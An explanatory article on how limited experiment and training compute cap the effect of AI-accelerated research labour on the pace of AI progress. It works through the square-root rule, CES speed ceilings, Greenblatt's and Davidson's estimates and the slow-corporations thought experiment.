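# How compute bottlenecks limit what faster AI research labour does for overall AI progress

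## What research labour and compute each contribute to AI progress

AI models improve because researchers find better methods for building them and because companies train them with more computing power, or compute, which means running large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. AI systems now help with the research by writing code, running experiments and analysing results at the companies that build them. If that help makes research staff several times more productive, AI progress should also speed up, but how much depends heavily on compute.

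In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the technical and safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff estimated that AI had made them roughly four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, offers one precise interpretation of this claim, which is that the company would be equally well off if all its technical staff had no AI help but worked four times faster at everything from coding to meetings. Redwood Research doubts that the true gain was so large. But if it was, why would AI not improve four times faster?

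If a team goes from designing ten experiments a week to designing forty, the company's chips can still run only ten of that size. The team can make real progress by choosing the ten most promising, shrinking some of them, or catching bugs that would have wasted a run, but it cannot run all forty at full size. Part of each new model's improvement also comes from a larger training run, and faster researchers do not add chips to the data centre.

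### Three uses of compute

Compute enters AI development at several different points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, distinguishes three uses of compute.

Experiment compute is used to test research ideas. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), before a final training run begins, companies use compute to run trials at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that models write), check which ideas work, and train models that they never release. This work produces knowledge of better methods.

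Training compute goes into the final run, the one that produces the model a company releases. It raises the capability of that model directly.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models. Chatbots use it to answer users, and coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps, also need it. When a coding agent works for a research team, inference compute supplies something close to labour.

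Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. According to Denain and Wu, the final training runs of released models took only about a tenth of the $5 billion. The totals are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

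Inference for research was probably small until coding agents became useful, and it has since grown quickly. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of total research spending goes to inference.

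In an analysis of bottlenecks, inference compute counts as part of research labour, because an estimate that AI makes staff four times faster already includes the work done by AI agents. Experiment compute can still limit how much those faster staff achieve. A chip running a coding agent cannot run an experiment at the same time, so a company that wants more of both has to buy more chips.

### Software progress and effective compute

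AI progress that comes from better methods is called software progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, counts every source of AI progress other than additional compute as software. This includes learning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training for particular kinds of task), scaffolding (the programs around a model that let it use tools and work in steps) and techniques that let a model reason for longer before it answers.

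GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains. The improvement must therefore have come from software rather than a larger final training run.

To put software and chips on one scale, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

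Software efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. It doubles when new methods reach the same capability with half the compute. Suppose a company trained last year's model with 100 units of compute, and this year it has 300 units and methods that are twice as efficient. Its effective compute is 300 × 2 = 600 units, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with 600 units and last year's methods. Better methods alone would have raised effective compute to 200 units, and more chips alone would have raised it to 300.

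The product is a simplification because it treats an improvement in method as worth the same factor in small and huge training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent improvements have helped more at the largest scales. The product is still the usual way to measure the two sources of progress in a common unit.

### Two steps from faster staff to faster AI progress

Research labour contributes to AI progress in two steps. First, labour and experiment compute together produce software progress. Then software progress and growth in training compute together produce overall AI progress. The effect of using AI in research can be measured as three speedups. The labour speedup is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. The software speedup is how many times faster software progress becomes as a result, and the overall speedup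 is how many times faster AI progress as a whole becomes.

Redwood Research describes a case in which staff work four times faster and the company also has four times the experiment compute. Software progress would then go four times faster, leaving aside that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and that four times as many chips are not quite as good as chips that run four times faster. If staff worked four times faster but experiment compute stayed the same, software progress would speed up by less than four times, and this shortfall is the compute bottleneck in its narrow sense.

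At the second step, some of the speedup is lost for a different reason, which is that faster research does not make training compute grow faster. Suppose, hypothetically, that in an ordinary year better methods double software efficiency and new chips double training compute, so effective compute doubles twice. If software progress then runs three times as fast while training compute grows as before, the year brings three doublings from software and one from chips. Overall progress is therefore only twice as fast, with four doublings a year instead of two.

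Compute therefore limits the effect of faster research labour on AI progress in two ways. The stock of chips for experiments is fixed, and compute is also a source of progress that labour does not accelerate.

How much is lost at the first step depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Economists call two things complements if each is of little use without the other, and substitutes if one can take the other's place. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives left and right shoes as an example of complements, and butter and margarine as an example of substitutes. A shop with a hundred left shoes and ten right ones can sell only ten pairs, however many more left shoes it gets.

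Research labour and experiment compute can partly substitute for each other. More careful thought can replace some experiments, because a researcher who has time to analyse old results may see that a planned run is pointless. But some methods work in small models and fail in large ones, and a team often has to train the large model to find out. How far labour can replace compute is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet specify how people, AI systems and experiment compute combine, because too little is known about how human and AI researchers differ and how much extra intelligence helps research.

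All three speedups are multiples of the rate of progress, not of how capable AI systems are. With an overall speedup of two, AI advances in six months as far as it would have in a year at the earlier pace. If that speedup lasted only a month, it would bring progress forward by one month. A speedup can still be evidence of how capable systems are. If Redwood Research came to believe in a fourfold labour speedup, it would expect major milestones much sooner, almost entirely because such a speedup would show that today's systems are further along than it had thought, and much less because of the faster progress itself.

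### Four measures of "productivity uplift"

Estimating the effect of faster research labour on AI progress starts with the labour speedup, but published figures for "productivity uplift" often measure something else. Redwood Research distinguishes four quantities.

| Measure | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Labour speedup | How many times faster would all staff have to work, with no AI help, to match what they achieve with it? |
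| Parallel labour increase | How many times more staff, with the same skills and knowledge of the company but no AI help, would match it? |
| Slowdown without AI | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the code, or of some other output, comes from AI? |

Adding more researchers contributes less than speeding up each researcher by the same factor, because some work has to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later. Somebody has to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, usually over several rounds, and a larger team cannot start the second round before the first has ended.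 Engineers who each worked ten times faster would finish each round sooner.

The slowdown without AI is the easiest of the four to investigate, because the work exists and someone can estimate how long it would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the analysis compared that with the time the staff had spent. The result is an upper bound on the time saved because, as Epoch AI notes in a similar exercise, engineers without AI would build less or build differently. Kwa lists things that METR staff now make and would not have made by hand, including a tool that draws the dependencies between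 all the tasks in a project and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI may do such a job twenty times faster than a person, but this adds little to research progress if the job was barely worth doing. For this reason, METR (2026) tried to distinguish how much faster people worked from how much more value they produced in a survey of people who use AI tools at work.

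The figures that companies publish most readily are for the share of work done by AI, and these are the least informative about speed. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the OpenAI figure as a measure of how much work people hand to agents, which is different from how many researchers the agents could replace.

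AI can write 90% of the code without making people ten times faster. Suppose an engineer spends half her day coding and the other half planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. Before AI, she wrote 100 lines a day. Now she still writes 100 and an agent adds 900, but 800 of those go into conveniences, such as a web page for browsing results, that add almost nothing to the research. Her useful code has doubled, but the other half of her job has not changed, so her labour speedup is below two, even before subtracting the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its code. If all 900 lines were useful, she would gain more, though still less than tenfold, and how much more would depend on whether extra code can substitute for some of the planning.

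Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the same argument about real figures. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood Research estimated that the share at Anthropic was nearer to 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. The figure changed greatly depending on what was counted, while the engineers' speed stayed the same. A reader objected that merged code has to pass review, so a company could not reach 90% by filling its codebase with rubbish. This objection has some force against bad code, but less against working code that nobody needed much. Redwood Research's own position is that there is no known way to convert the share of code AI writes into a speedup for the engineers.

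## The square-root rule and how to calculate an overall speedup

Two formulas convert a labour speedup, L, into an overall speedup, P. The first uses L to calculate the software speedup, S, which is how much faster software progress becomes if experiment compute stays the same. The second combines S with the growth of training compute to give P.

### From faster staff to faster software progress

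Redwood Research starts its conversion from the case where labour speed and experiment compute both rise X-fold. Research effort per unit of time then also rises X-fold, a property economists call constant returns to scale.

If labour speeds up and compute does not, the result depends on the production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an economics paper on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, sets up the problem this way, with cognitive labour and research compute as the two inputs. The simplest production function is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results:

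research effort = L^a × C^b

Here C is the multiple by which experiment compute has grown. This form carries an assumption, which is that every doubling of labour speed raises research effort by the same factor, whether it is the first doubling or the fourth. The exponents a and b are not independent. If L and C both rise X-fold, the formula gives an increase of X^(a + b), and constant returns to scale require that increase to equal X. The exponents therefore add up to one, and b = 1 − a. If experiment compute has not changed, C equals 1 and drops out, which leaves

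S = L^a

The labour exponent, a, measures how strongly software progress responds to labour alone. An exponent of 1 means that fixed compute does not hold research back, and an exponent of 0 means that faster staff add nothing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress in its main model, which amounts to a = 0. It gives simplicity as one reason, and an appendix discusses adding researchers back in.

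### The square-root rule

The square-root rule sets the labour exponent at one half, so S = √L, where L is the speed-up in labour and S is the resulting speed-up in software progress. If staff work four times faster, software progress doubles in speed. A tenfold speed-up would require staff to work a hundred times faster. Each doubling of labour speed makes software progress about 41% faster. Since the exponents on labour and experiment compute add up to one, the two have equal weight, and doubling the chips while staff work at their old speed would speed up progress by the same amount.

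One half is a round starting value for someone who thinks both inputs matter and has no strong reason to favour either. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that labour can replace compute in AI research more easily than critics suppose, but still uses one half as the weight on labour throughout its calculations. Redwood Research's preferred exponent, 0.55, is only slightly higher.

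Kwa's estimate of the labour speedup at Anthropic also uses a square root, but one unrelated to compute. He bases the estimate on the amount of code contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and he combines coding with the researcher's other work using a Cobb-Douglas function. This gives a labour speedup of √8, or about 2.83. Because the faster researchers still share the same chips, the square-root rule then requires a second square root to get the software speedup. Software progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, even if every new line of code is as useful as the old ones.

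### From software progress to overall progress

Overall progress is growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose that in an ordinary year software efficiency grows fourfold and training compute grows twofold. Effective compute then grows eightfold, which is three doublings. Two come from software and one from training compute, so the software share, w, is two thirds.

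Now let AI help make software progress S times as fast. Software brings 2 × S doublings a year and training compute still brings one, for a total of 2S + 1 where there used to be three. The overall speedup is (2S + 1)/3, or ⅔ × S + ⅓. For any software share, the same reasoning gives

P = w·S + (1 − w)

Labour and experiment compute are multiplied because they go into the same research, so a shortage of either makes the other less productive. Software progress and growth in training compute are added because each improves the next model independently. If all research on better methods stopped, S would be 0, but the company could still train a larger model with existing methods, and progress would continue at a fraction 1 − w of its old pace. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly put progress at zero.

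Because the terms add, the part of progress that comes from training compute makes the overall speedup smaller than the software speedup but doesn't cap it. With w = ⅔, a tenfold software speedup gives an overall speedup of 7, and a hundredfold one gives 67. If the effect of labour has a ceiling, it must come from experiment compute.

### Greenblatt's estimate of April 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied both formulas to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. He uses a labour exponent of 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for experiment compute, and he attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. The calculation has two lines:

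S = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15

P = ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

Without intermediate rounding, P is 1.76. A company whose staff actually worked four times faster would therefore make AI progress about 75% faster. Most of the loss comes from experiment compute, which reduces the speedup from 4 to 2.15.

The calculation also runs backwards, from a target for overall progress to the labour speedup that would reach it:

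S = (P − (1 − w)) / w, and then L = S^(1/a)

The target that matters most in this debate is P = 2, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, or two years' worth in one year. Anthropic treats this as a threshold in its assessment of the risks from automated research. With Greenblatt's constants, P = 2 requires S = 2.5, which in turn requires a labour speedup of about 5.3.

He is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well. He says the choice makes a big difference, which the table shows with the software share held at two thirds. The rows for 0.3 and 0.7 are calculated from his constants and are not figures he published.

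| Labour exponent (a) | Software speedup at L = 4 | Overall speedup at L = 4 | Labour speedup needed for P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

At the top of this range, a genuine fourfold labour speedup would already have doubled the pace of AI progress, while at the bottom staff would have to work 21 times faster for the same effect. So an outsider who knew exactly how productive Anthropic's researchers had become would still not know whether the company was near its threshold.

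Greenblatt's best guess in April 2026 was that the labour speedup was about 1.55, not four, which would make overall progress about 18% faster. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, cited a private estimate from him of 1.7, which would make it about 23% faster. Both percentages are calculated from his formula and constants.

### Three other answers for a doubling

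Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa finds that doubling the speed of research and development takes a labour speedup of 3.52, and that his own figure of 2.83 would make research and development 1.77 times as fast. His 3.52 is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3 because he calculates only the software speedup and doesn't account for software's share of overall AI progress. If that share is two thirds, the 1.77 becomes an overall speedup of about 1.5, and doubling the overall pace takes Greenblatt's labour speedup of 5.3. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole, so the higher requirement is the relevant one unless nearly all progress comes from software.

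Greenblatt describes his calculation as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model of AI timelines, with somewhat different constants. As Redwood Research understands that model, doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labour speedup of about 8. In the two simple formulas, this would correspond to a labour exponent of 0.44 if the software share is two thirds, or 0.53 if it is one half, a modest difference from Greenblatt's calculation.

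In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress through this channel would require an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported, or about 40-fold. The system card cites "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output", meaning the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% of extra output, but does not give a number. If the 40-fold uplift is a labour speedup, the formulas give a labour exponent of about 0.25 with a software share of two thirds, or about 0.3 with a share of one half. Both values are at or below the bottom of the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. With an exponent of 0.25 and a software share of two thirds, a fourfold labour speedup would make AI progress only about 28% faster.

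Greenblatt is very sceptical that a real fortyfold labour speedup would only double the pace of progress. He suggests that the survey answers may reflect a general impression with no clear relation to labour speedup as he defines it. If staff who answer "four" are really working 1.5 times as fast, an answer of "forty" might correspond to a labour speedup of five or ten, which would make the two estimates compatible. The system card also cites diminishing returns to research effort as a reason why doubling productivity would not double progress, while Greenblatt deliberately leaves them out, so the gap between 5.3 and 40 is not entirely a disagreement about compute.

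### Speedups under the square-root rule

The next table applies the square-root rule to labour speedups ranging from Greenblatt's April estimate to 30, with software shares of one half and two thirds. The resulting speedups are calculated from the two formulas and are not anyone's published forecast.

| Labour speedup (L) | Software speedup (S = √L) | Overall speedup if w = ½ | Overall speedup if w = ⅔ |
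|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.08 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 5.48 | 3.24 | 3.98 |

If half of progress comes from software, doubling the pace of AI progress (P = 2) requires S = 3, which takes a labour speedup of 9. If the software share is two thirds, it requires only S = 2.5, which takes a labour speedup of 6.25. The choice of w changes P by only four percentage points at the labour speedups Greenblatt thinks AI companies have today, but at a labour speedup of 30 the two columns differ by about three quarters of today's pace of progress.

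For small changes, multiplication gives an approximate answer. If staff become 10% faster, software progress becomes about a × 10% faster, and overall progress about a × w × 10% faster. Under the square-root rule, overall progress becomes about 3.3% faster with w = ⅔ and 2.5% faster with w = ½. With Greenblatt's constants, it becomes about 3.7% faster. So a small percentage gain in labour speed makes overall progress faster by between a quarter and two fifths of that percentage.

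The shortcut of taking a third of the labour gain overstates overall progress when the gain is large. A labour speedup of 4 is a gain of 300%, so the shortcut gives an overall speedup of 2, while the full formula with w = ⅔ gives 1.67. Each further increase in labour speed adds less to overall progress than the one before, because the same chips are shared among more ideas.

### When the figure is about more staff

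The L in these formulas is a labour speedup, meaning how many times faster researchers work. If a company says that AI is worth as much to it as doubling its research staff, it is describing more people working in parallel, and that figure has to be discounted before it goes into the formula. Forecasters have done this by raising the increase in staff to the power 0.7, so twice the staff counts as a labour speedup of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. This discount is separate from the compute bottleneck and would apply even with unlimited chips.

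The two reductions compound. Suppose AI help is worth a fourfold increase in staff. The discount turns this into a labour speedup of 2.6, and the square-root rule turns that into a software speedup of 1.6. With a software share (w) of two thirds, the overall speedup is 1.42, whereas a fourfold labour speedup would have given an overall speedup of 1.67. Under the square-root rule, doubling the pace of AI progress requires a labour speedup of 6.25 if w = ⅔ and 9 if w = ½. Reaching those speedups would take about 14 times the staff and about 23 times the staff, respectively.

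This could explain part of Anthropic's high figure, if its staff were thinking of extra colleagues when they answered the survey. With the same discount, Greenblatt's requirement of 5.3 becomes an elevenfold increase in staff. That is still far below 40, so confusion between the two measures could not explain the whole difference.

The power of 0.7 is a guess, and a stronger discount is possible. If the discount were also a square root, so that four times the staff counted only as twice the speed, the fourfold increase would give an overall speedup of 1.28. If the labour exponent was estimated by comparing companies' headcounts with their progress, it already includes the loss from working in parallel, and applying the power of 0.7 as well would count that loss twice.

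### What the formulas assume

The software speedup compares a company that has AI help with the same company, on the same date and with the same chips, if it had none. Compute is "fixed" only within this comparison, and the company can still buy more chips over time. Growth in compute also speeds up research, but it is counted separately. Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year, which with an exponent of 0.45 multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year even if labour does not change. He also describes a two-year case in which compute grows eightfold while the labour speedup reaches 3.52, and calculates that research and development would go 5.1 times faster. AI help accounts for only a factor of 2 in that case, and the additional chips account for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

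Using AI agents can also reduce the compute available for experiments, because the agents need chips too. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its experiment compute to running coding agents and gets a labour speedup of 4. C is now 0.8, and under the square-root rule the software speedup is √4 × √0.8, or about 1.8 instead of 2. The trade is still well worth making, but S = L^a would overstate the gain because it leaves out C.

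Both formulas describe the rate of progress at one moment. As researchers use up the easier improvements, the next ones take more effort, and Greenblatt sets this aside. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes it in an equation for algorithmic progress, in which A is the level of the algorithms and E is the research input, in that paper experiment compute:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

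Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. A larger β means that a further 1% improvement gets harder more quickly as algorithms get better. Let E now stand for total research effort, from both labour and compute, and suppose that AI help gives it a one-off, permanent doubling. Software progress is then twice as fast at first if λ is 1, as in Greenblatt's calculation, and less than twice as fast if λ is below 1. But A now grows faster than it otherwise would, which raises the denominator and gradually brings the growth rate back towards its old path. The company keeps the lead it has gained, but progress does not continue at the initial faster rate unless the labour speedup keeps rising. An overall speedup of 1.75 therefore does not guarantee 1.75 years of progress in the following year.

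The Cobb-Douglas function is also more reliable for small multiples than for large ones. Greenblatt offers his exponents for increases of less than about thirtyfold and warns that the relationship might be quite different when inputs grow by orders of magnitude. The main alternative is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which has a parameter for how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.5, which makes them fairly strong complements, a labour speedup of L gives a software speedup of 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5). If staff become 10% faster, this function and the square-root rule both give software progress that is just under 5% faster, so the effects of a small gain wouldn't show which is right. At a labour speedup of 4, the CES function gives 1.6 and the square-root rule gives 2. At 30, they give 1.9 and 5.5 respectively,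 so the last row of the table above depends almost entirely on which function is closer to the truth.

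## When extra labour stops helping: speed ceilings and thought experiments

The square-root rule puts no upper limit on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. Under the rule, if research staff worked a million times faster, software would progress a thousand times faster on the same chips. Critics of the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself think extra labour would stop helping long before that point.

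In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought sets out the objection that limited compute would cap the speed of AI progress. Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so they train models and look at the results, which takes compute. Better planning makes each experiment more useful, but only until the experiments are about as well designed as they can be. After that, the objection goes, more researchers would add nothing, however able they were. Davidson adds that, on this view, progress would then slow down from its peak, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last one did.

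Davidson was responding to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, which argues that AI research probably needs both thought and experimental data. If the two are complements, software progress can speed up only until compute runs short, and then someone has to make and install more chips. Their evidence is indirect. Of the kinds of software they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Programming libraries and early AI coding tools had already automated a good deal of research work in many fields without dramatic acceleration. Erdil and Barnett also cite Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. They say a value like that would end a software-driven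 acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Epoch AI concedes that this evidence is weak and that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. For example, rising investment that paid for both more chips and more researchers could also explain the matching growth rates.

### How the CES function produces a speed ceiling

The CES function turns the objection into numbers. With L for labour, C for experiment compute and S for the software speedup, as before, it is

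S = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α measures how much compute matters at today's mix of labour and compute. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1) and complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1). As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, which with equal weights is the square-root rule.

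A negative ρ produces a ceiling. With compute fixed, C is 1, so the compute term is just α. The labour term contains L^ρ, which shrinks as L grows when ρ is negative (with ρ = −1 it is 1/L). With unlimited labour it vanishes, and what remains is

speed ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, α is one half. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so no amount of labour could more than double the speed of software progress. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. The manufacturing estimate of σ = 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of 5. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

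The next table gives the software speedup for several labour speedups, calculated from the formula with equal weights.

| Labour speedup (L) | ρ = 0 (square-root rule) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

At a labour speedup of 4, the square-root rule's estimate is too high by at most a quarter, even if labour and compute are fairly strong complements. At a speedup of 100, it could be too high by a factor of five. The rule is fairly safe to use for the labour speedups that AI companies plausibly have today, but not for those that full automation might bring.

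Doubling the overall pace of AI progress falls between these cases. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, doubling the pace requires a labour speedup of 6.25 under the square-root rule, 7.7 if ρ is −0.2, and 10.8 if ρ is −0.4. If ρ is −1, no labour speedup is enough, because software progress can become at most 2 times as fast, which makes overall progress only 1.67 times as fast.

The ceiling is very sensitive to α, which Davidson treats as the less important parameter. With ρ at −0.2, raising the weight on compute from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, and reducing it to one third raises the ceiling to 243. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, infer a weight of roughly two thirds from OpenAI's spending. So someone who knew ρ exactly could still be wrong about the ceiling by a factor of four or more.

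### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Economic theory does not determine the value of ρ in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves this bottleneck out of its model. Davidson argued in April 2025 that labour can replace compute in AI research more easily than it can replace machines in a factory.

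Two of his arguments are reasons to distrust the economists' estimates of ρ. First, ρ is hard to estimate accurately because many other things change along with the inputs. Second, the estimates tend to come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands. Both points are fair, but neither is evidence for a high ceiling over a low one, and nobody has tested the square-root rule over that range either.

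Davidson's more specific reason is that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero when they cover longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested an explanation. A factory that suddenly gets more workers and no more machines can't do much with them at first, but over the years people invent ways of producing that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks that very fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. In principle they could even do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiment compute, though he accepts that this would never be practical. But researchers also have to test new ways of doing research. If it takes large experiments to learn whether tiny ones can replace them, the available chips limit how fast the adjustment can go.

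The economic estimates also describe what happens when a firm gets more workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson expects compute to limit the gains from intelligence and speed less, because ability matters so much in research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, gives a reason for caution. It models research as many complementary tasks, some of which machines perform. In the model, making the machines 1% better at their tasks speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. That share falls as the machines improve, because more of the budget then goes to the tasks they can't do. Smarter AI researchers would therefore face the same kind of bottleneck as more numerous ones, unless they could also get more out of the scarce input.

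Davidson argues that AI can help researchers run more experiments on a fixed amount of compute, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute required for a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that capability.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and a company can't run more of those without more chips. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) describes some supporting evidence from the University of Chicago's XLab, where research found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and check. The measured value of σ also depends on whether experiments must be this large. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* finds that labour and compute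 are strong complements when its model accounts for the size of leading AI models, but substitutes when it doesn't.

Davidson gives two answers to the sceptic. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed. The second answer is less convincing than the first, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and their extra work could have made up for the drop in large experiments.

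Davidson's conclusion depends most on his judgement of which ceilings are believable. If today's AI companies suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but no new chips, those researchers could choose experiments better, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every layer of the software. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3 and one of about 30 to a ρ of −0.2, so he rejects nearly all of the economists' estimates. But he based these limits on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so a reader who finds a ceiling of 5 believable has little reason to change their mind. He says that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

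Lastly, he points out that complements describe a process that is limited by its weakest input, while AI might improve by several routes, only one of which would have to escape the compute bottleneck. Researchers could, for instance, extrapolate from small experiments or build better scaffolding around existing models. This helps his case if the routes are independent. However, most of them still use some compute, and a company that had to rely on a single route would use up its easy gains sooner.

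Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that in this range compute would make little difference until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The first table suggests that compute would make a difference earlier. With a thousand times the labour, software progress would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. This gap matters a great deal for forecasts of the next few years, though it looks small on a chart that covers many powers of ten. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, a forecast that also depends on how progress feeds back into research.

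### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) first consider how much a company would lose if its researchers were fifty times slower, because people find it hard to imagine what researchers fifty times faster than themselves would achieve. They compare three imaginary companies whose AI chips are Nvidia H100s.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
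|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median researcher at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired quickly | All like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers who each work fifty times faster than a person, so each does fifty years of work in one calendar year. The companies have different numbers of chips only so that their total compute is equal, and the thought experiment ignores practical problems such as fitting a long training run into SlowCorp's single week.

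Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp by a similar amount in the other direction, so its software progress should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp's. His best guess is around 20 times faster. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, overall progress would be about 14 times faster.

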